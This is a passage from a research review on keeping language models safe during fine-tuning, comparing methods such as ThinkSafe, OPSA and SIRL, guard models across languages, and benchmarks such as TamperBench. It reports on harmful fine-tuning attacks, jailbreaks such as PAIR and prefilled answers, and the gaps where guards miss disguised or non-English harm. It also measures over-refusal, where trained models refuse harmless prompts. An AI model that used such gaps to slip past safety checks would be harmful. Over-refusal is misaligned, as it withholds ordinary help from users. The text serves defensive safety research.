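| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety score on six of the seven models in the study, and any loss in reasoning was small. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged which test responses were harmful, so some of the measured safety gain may come from models learning what this guard accepts rather than becoming safer.

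Most of the safety improvement comes from the instruction. In a version without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept a prompt only if the guard accepted all five. The resulting Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 21.3, slightly worse than before training. A prompt that the model handles safely 60% of the time passes this filter only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$), so the data consist mainly of prompts that the model already handled safely.

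### Why the model's own answers do less damage

The case for self-written data rests on a simple property of the KL divergence. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model's response to some prompt passes the guard, and let $p^+$ be the model's own distribution over the responses that pass. For any other distribution $r$ over accepted responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \parallel p) = -\ln\alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \parallel p^+)$$

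The first term is the minimum change needed to give only accepted answers. The second is zero only if $r$ equals $p^+$, so using the model's own accepted answers keeps the change to this minimum.

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with refusal A 6% of the time, refusal B 4% of the time and instructions the other 90% of the time. Its accepted answers are then 60% A and 40% B, and the KL divergence of that mix from the model's original distribution is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. For a teacher that always writes B, the divergence would be 3.22. The instruction in ThinkSafe may also change the mix by raising the probability of some refusals more than others. If it led to 30% A and 70% B, the divergence would be 2.49, still well below the teacher's.

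This argument is about how much training has to change the model, and a smaller change doesn't guarantee better reasoning or safety. For example, STAR-1 made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B safer than ThinkSafe did. But models seem to learn more easily from their own data. Swapping data between two models of similar size lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score by 22.6 points, so a teacher's style can matter more than its size.

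The reasoning in the refusals also seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on refusals without it, the model's safety score worsened from 19.1 to 33.7 and its reasoning performance fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. The drop in reasoning performance conflicts somewhat with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that LoRA training on plain refusals leaves reasoning nearly intact. The smallest Qwen model became slightly safer without the reasoning, so the effect of removing it probably depends on the model.

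### A frozen copy as the teacher

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of responses, whatever the model would write by that point in training. On-policy self-distillation has the model write new responses as it trains. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt with an additional safety context and supplies its own probabilities for each token. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. Its basic loss is

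$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $c$ is the safety context. (The experiments average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction.) Unlike SafeGrad's KL loss, this one provides a gradient from the first step, because only the copy reads the context. The copy might then give "Sure" a probability of 0.05 while the model in training gives it 0.5, so training pushes towards refusal.

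How well the method works depends on the context. Fu and colleagues compared 30 candidate contexts by their flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which adding the context turns an unsafe response into a safe one. They trained each of three models with three contexts, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to less harm after training. Harmless prompts get a different context, which encourages helpful answers.

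The table compares OPSA with the OPSA paper's own full fine-tuning version of ThinkSafe. Over-refusal is the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the model refuses. The reasoning score here also includes coding.

| Model | Harmful: initial | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Over-refusal: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: initial | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 24.4% | 7.6% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
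| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 20.8% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 11.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 8.7% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 8.1% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

OPSA usually has the better balance, but both methods cause over-refusal. Before training, every model refused fewer than 1% of these harmless prompts. After training with either method, refusal rates were much higher on these prompts than on XSTest, where they were at most about 5%, so testing only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

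Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to training on the model's own current responses. But they also searched for the best context, while their version of ThinkSafe apparently kept its original instruction. When Lee and colleagues gave on-policy self-distillation the same instruction as ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B, the two safety scores were almost equal, at 28.9 and 29.7. Reasoning was 1.7 points better. A good part of OPSA's safety gain may therefore come from better wording of the context.

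Relying on wording is also much faster. In the same comparison, ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including data generation, while reinforcement learning with a guard's scores took 21 and on-policy self-distillation took 37. A ThinkSafe variant with a KL penalty on harmless prompts took 3.5 hours and reached a safety score of 26.4, better than both slower methods.

OPSA protects best against attacks that force the first words of an answer. These attacks never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B after OPSA training. OPSA did worse against PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers. PAIR succeeded against Qwen3-8B 12.8% of the time after OPSA training and 8.6% of the time after ThinkSafe training.

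### Confidence as the reward

The most radical proposal uses no guard, teacher or written context during training. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, noticed that aligned models are more certain of their words when they refuse than when they give harmful answers. They measure this with entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

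If the next token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and equal probabilities give 0.69. Across 1,000 jailbreak attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones.

Their method, SIRL (safety instincts reinforcement learning), uses the negative of this average entropy as the reward. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training favours those with lower entropy than the others in the group. Suppose two refusals have entropies of 0.4 and 0.6, and two harmful answers have 1.0 and 1.2. After the method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the refusals score 1.26 and 0.63 and the harmful answers −0.63 and −1.26. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

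Shen and colleagues used SIRL to train four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 prompts. The average success rate of 20 jailbreak methods fell from 4–17% to 0–1.3%. With direct preference optimization, which needs pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 1.8–4.0%. SIRL also preserved maths and coding skills, whereas supervised training on safe answers damaged them badly. Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to stop. One, a random search over prompts, still succeeded 11–29% of the time on the Qwen models.

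In a control experiment, random rewards hardly changed safety, and rewarding high entropy made Llama-3.1-8B less safe, so confidence does carry information about safety. But the reward doesn't measure harm directly. If all the responses to a prompt are harmful, SIRL reinforces the most confident one. A model that has just trained on harmful data may be very confident in its harmful answers, and SIRL would then make it worse. SIRL therefore suits a model that is already aligned, but using it to repair a misaligned model is risky.

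The prompts also carry outside information, because although they have no labels, they come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that people built to study harm. On such prompts, the most confident response is usually a refusal. Training for too long makes the model refuse some harmless questions. With a weak KL penalty, its score on a general reasoning test also fell by 5.6 points. The researchers recommend stopping early or using a stronger penalty. Either way, someone has to measure safety and over-refusal to know when to stop.

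### Repeated rounds of self-training

Lee and colleagues suggest repeating ThinkSafe over several rounds. The frozen copy provides a fixed standard within a round, but the next round would use a copy of the model that the previous round produced. Errors could therefore accumulate, as they could with a KL penalty whose reference model changes each round.

Harmless prompts alone would make this riskier. When a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, the expected gradient at the first step is zero:

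$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

On average, then, the model shouldn't change. But the updates from a finite set of answers don't cancel out exactly, and further steps on the same answers make the model favour them over others it could have written. If its refusals drift, nothing in a set of recipes and maths solutions will correct them. After several rounds, the model could become less safe even though it wrote every answer itself and all of them were harmless. A guard wouldn't detect this from the training data. Including harmful prompts in every round, or always using the original aligned model as the reference, would reduce the risk.

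### What these methods remove and what they move

Some of these methods do reduce the need for outside supervision. ThinkSafe and OPSA don't need a stronger model to write safe reasoning, and SIRL doesn't need anyone to label or compare answers. With one-shot repair, a provider can restore behaviour that a model used to have without collecting thousands of refusals. For ordinary harmful requests, safety doesn't require a large curated dataset for every fine-tuning job.

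But most of the supervision these methods depend on took place earlier, when the starting model was trained for safety. In the one-shot results, the same example brought Llama-3.1-8B to 0% but left Mistral-7B at 17.3%, because Mistral had been less safe to begin with. If the example itself supplied the safety, the two models should have ended closer together. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that ThinkSafe may not work on a base model without safety training. Bianchi and colleagues needed several hundred examples to teach refusal to models that had no safety training.

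The remaining supervision is easy to overlook because it is not part of the training loss. ThinkSafe and OPSA need harmful prompts to be identified, and ThinkSafe also relies on a guard model trained on other people's labels. A search over settings, examples or contexts needs a safety test to choose among the candidates. These inputs add little work per job, since a provider can prepare most of them once and reuse them. However, mistakes about what counts as harmful would enter through them.

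## What makes outside supervision hard to scale

Reusing the same safety data for every job keeps costs down, but a new base model, a revised safety policy or an added language can make some of the supervision out of date, and replacing it adds to the cost. The table compares what the main methods need and what they miss. The renewal column is inferred from the inputs each method uses.

| Method | What the provider supplies | Who makes it | When to renew it | Extra computation | What it leaves uncovered |
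|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Instruct | A few hundred harmful prompts with refusals | People write the prompts, a model writes the refusals | New policy, field or language | A few percent more data | Harms missing from the set, long training |
| Lisa | Safety examples and the last checkpoint | As above | As above | Up to about 8% | Heavily poisoned data |
| Safe LoRA, AsFT | Aligned and unaligned weights | The model's developer | New base model | One projection at the end (Safe LoRA), nearly four times the step time (AsFT) | Models released only in aligned form |
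| GuardSpace | About 1,000 prompts | Public datasets | New base model or kind of harm | One projector per model | Prompts unlike the calibration set |
| Safety anchor | One to eight harmful prompts | Anyone with a list of them | New base model | About 7% | Jailbreaks, later parts of an answer |
| SafeGrad | 20 to 100 harmful prompts, reference model | Public datasets, the developer | New base model or kind of harm | About 2.4 times the step time | Faults of the reference model |
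| Chance constraint | 5,000 safety examples | Public dataset | New policy or language | About twice the step time | Prompts unlike the safety set |
| STAR-DSS | Guard model, reference model | The guard's developer, using human labels | New policy or language | Guard scoring for every dataset | Harmless data that weaken refusals |
| Safe RLHF | Rankings and harm labels | Crowdworkers | Every training round | A full reinforcement learning run | Rare severe answers hidden by the average |
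| KL penalty on customer data | Reference model | The developer | New base model | Reference outputs for every example | Later training without the penalty |
| One-shot repair | One prompt with a refusal | A search over 256 examples | Every fine-tuned model | About a minute | Misbehaviour other than failing to refuse |
| ThinkSafe | Labelled prompts, an instruction, a guard | Public dataset, the guard's developer | New policy or base model | About three hours for a very small model | Whatever the guard misses |

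Most of these inputs come with the model or already exist in public datasets. For GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues took two sets of 520 prompts from public collections. Only Safe RLHF needs people to label new answers in every round.

Renewing a constraint for a new base model usually takes little work, because a computer can recalculate a projector or a set of reference probabilities. A policy change is harder to automate, because someone has to decide which requests the model should now treat differently.

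### A simple cost account

The total cost has four parts:

$$C = S + N\,(h\,g\,p + a) + R$$

$S$ is the one-time cost of the supervision, and $R$ is the cost of renewing it. $N$ is the number of jobs, and each takes $g$ GPU-hours at a price of $p$. The method adds a fraction $h$ to the computation, and $a$ is the fixed cost of each job, such as the cost of testing the finished model.

Suppose a GPU-hour costs \$3 and a safety example costs \$4 to write and check. Translating an example and checking the translation costs another \$2 per language. A provider runs 20,000 jobs a year of one GPU-hour each, while a developer makes a single run of 50,000 GPU-hours. Both start with 5,000 English examples and add five languages. Testing costs \$0.50 for each of the provider's small models and \$500 for the developer's large one. The provider also rewrites 1,000 examples after a policy change and spends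 \$500 on each of two new base models.

| Term | 20,000 small jobs | One large run |
|---|---|---|
| First safety set | \$20,000 | \$20,000 |
| Extra computation, if each step takes twice as long | \$60,000 | \$150,000 |
| Extra computation, with an overhead of 8% | \$4,800 | \$12,000 |
| Tests of finished models | \$10,000 | \$500 |
| Five more languages | \$50,000 | \$50,000 |
| Policy change and new base models | \$5,000 | – |

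Extra computation is the largest cost for both if the method doubles the step time, but the languages cost the most if the overhead is 8%. The computing bill depends on total GPU-hours, so splitting the same work into more jobs doesn't change it.

The number of jobs matters much more when each job needs human attention. If an engineer paid \$60 an hour spends ten minutes choosing a penalty weight for each dataset, the provider pays \$200,000 a year for 20,000 datasets, and the developer pays \$10 for one. In experiments, the best penalty weight often differed between tasks, which supports this concern. A method that works with one setting for every customer may therefore be worth a fair amount of extra computation.

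Doubling the step time is probably avoidable for the large run. Using ten safety examples for every 1,000 task examples of similar length would add about 1%, or \$1,500, to the cost, but the estimate of the safety gradient would be just as noisy as before.

Specialist labour could change the cost of supervision more than any of these factors. At \$50 per example, 5,000 medical examples would cost \$250,000, but 50 would cost \$2,500. Methods that work with a few dozen examples would make specialist supervision affordable, if the aligned model already behaves well in that field.

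### Is the amount of supervision an obstacle?

Huang and colleagues don't measure how much compute it takes to repeat safety training after each fine-tuning job, but the settings of one of their experiments allow a rough estimate. They aligned a model with 50 passes over 1,000 examples and then fine-tuned it with 20 passes over another 1,000. If the examples are of similar length, repeating the alignment would take about two and a half times as much training as the job itself. That is a lot of extra training, but for ordinary refusals, repairing the model with a handful of examples avoids most of it.

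Larger jobs may still need more supervision. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), the harmful score after plain fine-tuning rose from 16.2 with 1,000 user examples to 63.2 with 2,500. The share of harmful examples was apparently constant, so the larger datasets contained more of them. The paper's method uses as many safety examples as user examples. If it needs that ratio, a job with 100,000 user examples would need 100,000 safety examples. But the ratio may have been chosen for convenience, and SafeGrad and the safety anchor got good results with far fewer safety examples.

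### What fine-tuning services do

Microsoft reports that Azure screens fine-tuning data and tests the finished model, which suggests that at least one large provider can run safety checks on each job. Testing can reveal damage that screening missed, but it doesn't repair the damage. Neither check limits what training may change, and their use doesn't show whether Azure also applies a constraint during training.

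Researchers assume a provider that fully controls training and has its own safety data. They use this assumption to define the problem they want to solve, so it isn't evidence of what companies do. OpenAI's practice will soon matter less because its fine-tuning service is closing. Researchers have tested constraints mostly on open models that they trained themselves.

### Safety data that work in one language

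There is fairly strong evidence that English tests can miss damage in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the training data.

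After fine-tuning on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning the same model on English barely changed its compliance in English, and fine-tuning on other languages usually lowered it. A provider that tested only in English could have concluded that the Portuguese model was safe.

The damage doesn't always appear in the language of the training data. After fine-tuning on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 50.5% of English requests, up from 34.5%, but its compliance in Hindi fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. For two of the smallest models, compliance in the training language rose more when that language was widely used than when it had less text online. Models are usually more vulnerable in languages with little training data, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 configurations of closed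 models were more vulnerable in English.

Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings, but Gemma-3-1B also became less safe with gentler ones. They applied no constraint, so they didn't test whether English safety examples would prevent the damage. According to *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), most earlier defences focus on one language or don't account for language. The gap in coverage is plausible, but measuring it would require testing the constraints themselves.

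*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives more direct measurements of guard models, listing their F1 scores on a benchmark of responses in 17 languages. F1, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of harmful responses that a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | All 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 68.0 | 63.5 |
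| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 |

Pham and colleagues used WildGuard to sort their English safety data. WildGuard would sort Arabic data much less reliably, while Qwen3Guard should sort it nearly as well as it sorts English data.

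Some apparent gaps between languages come from using different tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that the 4B Qwen3Guard scores 83.6 on English responses and 78.1 across 17 languages, a difference of 5.5 points. The difference is only 1.2 points in the table above, which uses the same benchmark for every language.

Smaller guard models can miss many harmful prompts in some languages. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested two versions of Llama Guard 3 on 100 harmful prompts. The reported scores appear to be F1 values, which would mean that the 1-billion-parameter version caught 98 prompts in English and 61 in Bengali, while the 8-billion-parameter version caught 98 and 91. The test was small and included no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often either version raised false alarms.

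Training guards in more languages largely closes the gap with English, at least for the languages tested so far. In *CultureGuard* (2025), an English guard averaged 64.2 across languages, while the same underlying model trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that the score for English and the average for ten Indian languages differ by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

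A provider may not need data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a guard on 13 of them. At the illustrative price of \$10,000 per language, data for 13 would cost \$130,000 instead of \$1 million for all 100.

Machine translation would be cheaper still, but its quality varies. Native speakers who checked the translations by Hawkins and colleagues rated 17% of the Irish sample inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. They also rated 39% of the Tagalog sample only partly accurate. Language coverage therefore looks more like an expense than a fundamental limit.

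### Rules that general guards don't know

A guard can understand a language perfectly and still apply the wrong rules. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with rules extracted from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. It disguises requests that break these rules as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, and it includes responses chosen to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

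The table shows the share of rule-breaking texts that each guard caught.

| Guard | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| BabelGuard 7B, given the rule | 99% | 97% | 49% |

This isn't a fair ranking of the guards, because the first two used their own general categories while the others were given the relevant rule. Zhao and colleagues also trained BabelGuard on requests from their own dataset. Some of the rules concern how organisations develop and deploy AI, which an ordinary safety classifier is unlikely to cover. The low scores therefore reflect mismatched policies more than weak language skills.

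The last two guards may be cheaper to update because they read the rule along with each request. If a guard can follow a rule supplied this way, a provider may be able to change its policy by editing text instead of collecting new labels. But gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of the plain requests that were safe, and both guards missed more than half of the unsafe responses even when given the rule.

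The same problem probably affects medicine, law and finance, where a harmful answer may look like ordinary professional advice. An answer that gives the wrong dose contains no forbidden words, so a judge needs medical knowledge to notice the error. These results are about regulation, though, and don't measure medical or legal safety.

Even a good guard may apply a different standard from the provider's. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent safety policies across datasets and guards. Adding more examples doesn't resolve these differences, because someone has to choose the policy first.

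### When the judge is weaker than the model

Weak judges are the most serious worry for very capable models, and the one with the least direct evidence. In most of the experiments with a judge, the supervised models were small and the harms were easy to recognise. For example, Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to supervise a 3-billion-parameter model.

A judge can be less capable than the model in some respects and still supervise it. For example, it can recognise a request for malware without being able to write the malware. Supervision becomes difficult when recognising the harm takes as much expertise as producing it, as with a subtle flaw in a long piece of code.

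*BabelSafe* provides some indirect evidence that a smaller judge can miss violations that better judges recognise. BabelGuard, a judge with 7 billion parameters, missed about half of the responses that a group of five much stronger models had labelled unsafe. The researchers had kept only responses on which at least four of the five agreed. But the responses came from an 8B model and were deliberately difficult, and BabelGuard hadn't trained on responses from this dataset. The experiment also didn't use BabelGuard's verdicts to constrain a model.

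Reasoning models add another difficulty because a judge may have to read a long, informal trace as well as the answer. *TRACE* (2026) compared guards on these models' prompts, traces and answers. Some guards blocked a lot of safe content, while others missed unsafe content. The 8B version of PolyGuard consistently outperformed the 0.5B version, which suggests that size helps within a family. In the STAR-DSS experiments, however, larger guards weren't reliably better.

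The labels used to measure judges are also uncertain. People agreed with *BabelSafe*'s labels 81.6% of the time on average. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark labels too much harmless text as harmful, which makes guards appear to miss more harmful text than they do. This explanation favors the guard's developers, but it's plausible given how much safety policies differ.

It is reasonable to argue that constraints will fail when a model is more capable than its judge, but no one has measured how often this happens. In a direct test, experts would label a strong model's answers in a difficult field, and researchers would then constrain the model using only a weaker judge. If the experts still found harm in answers the judge had approved, that would show that the constraint is limited by what the judge can detect.

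### Few tests on large models

Entesari and Fazlyab tested models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, a typical size for this research. However, Kaczér and colleagues tested their defences on a 32B model, and one-shot repair worked on Llama-2-70B and GPT-4.1.

Larger models seem to need protection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. These preliminary attacks used no constraint during training, so they don't show whether constraints would work on models of that size.

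Memory is a more concrete problem, since a second copy of a 70B model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With LoRA, a provider can avoid the second copy by switching off the added matrices to get the reference model's outputs, though the model still has to process the text twice. With full fine-tuning, the provider can store the reference outputs for a small safety set in advance. The limited range of model sizes tested is therefore mainly a gap in the evidence, and these results don't show that constraints stop working above a certain size.

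### Results that can't be compared

A provider choosing between defences can't simply compare their published scores. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reviewed 24 defences and found that over 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. The paper introduces a toolkit for running different defences under the same conditions and tries it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven tasks.

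Their results for Lisa are mixed. With Alpaca data that were 30% harmful, attack success was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for plain LoRA. But with harmless data, the rate reached 39% for Lisa on some tasks, while plain LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%. Part of this may come from the scoring, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Lisa often trains on safe answers that aren't refusals, and the scoring would count such answers as successful attacks. But the scoring can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o-mini also rated some of Lisa's answers as more harmful.

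The strength of the attack varies just as much. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests its method with ten harmful examples. Goel and colleagues used 300 and trained on each one 20 times, for a total of 6,000 exposures. Entesari and Fazlyab's hardest setting had 10,000 exposures.

*TamperBench*, the successor to *SafeTuneBed*, shows how much this can matter. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that didn't reduce general ability by more than 10%. They also tuned the defences, including a hardening method called Booster. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, tuning Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a strong attack, the harm score was 0.82 or higher with every version of the defences they tuned. Papers that report their results accurately could therefore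 disagree about whether Booster works, depending on which attack they tested.

*TamperBench* evaluates only methods that harden a model in advance, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune without the constraint. A similar benchmark for constraints would have to vary the attack, the customer's task and the language, and tune every method equally. In Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, for instance, SaLoRA gave almost no protection on SST-2, with a harmful score of 0.540 compared with 0.546 for plain fine-tuning. They took each defence's settings from its original paper where they could, so the poor result may be partly due to settings that didn't suit the new models.

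Outside researchers also need models they can test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left several newer hardening methods out of its comparison, partly because none had public models.

Separate studies can still agree on the direction of a result even when their scores aren't comparable. Goel and colleagues, *SafeTuneBed*, and Entesari and Fazlyab all found that Vaccine gave little protection against large amounts of harmful data, although the three used different models and classifiers.
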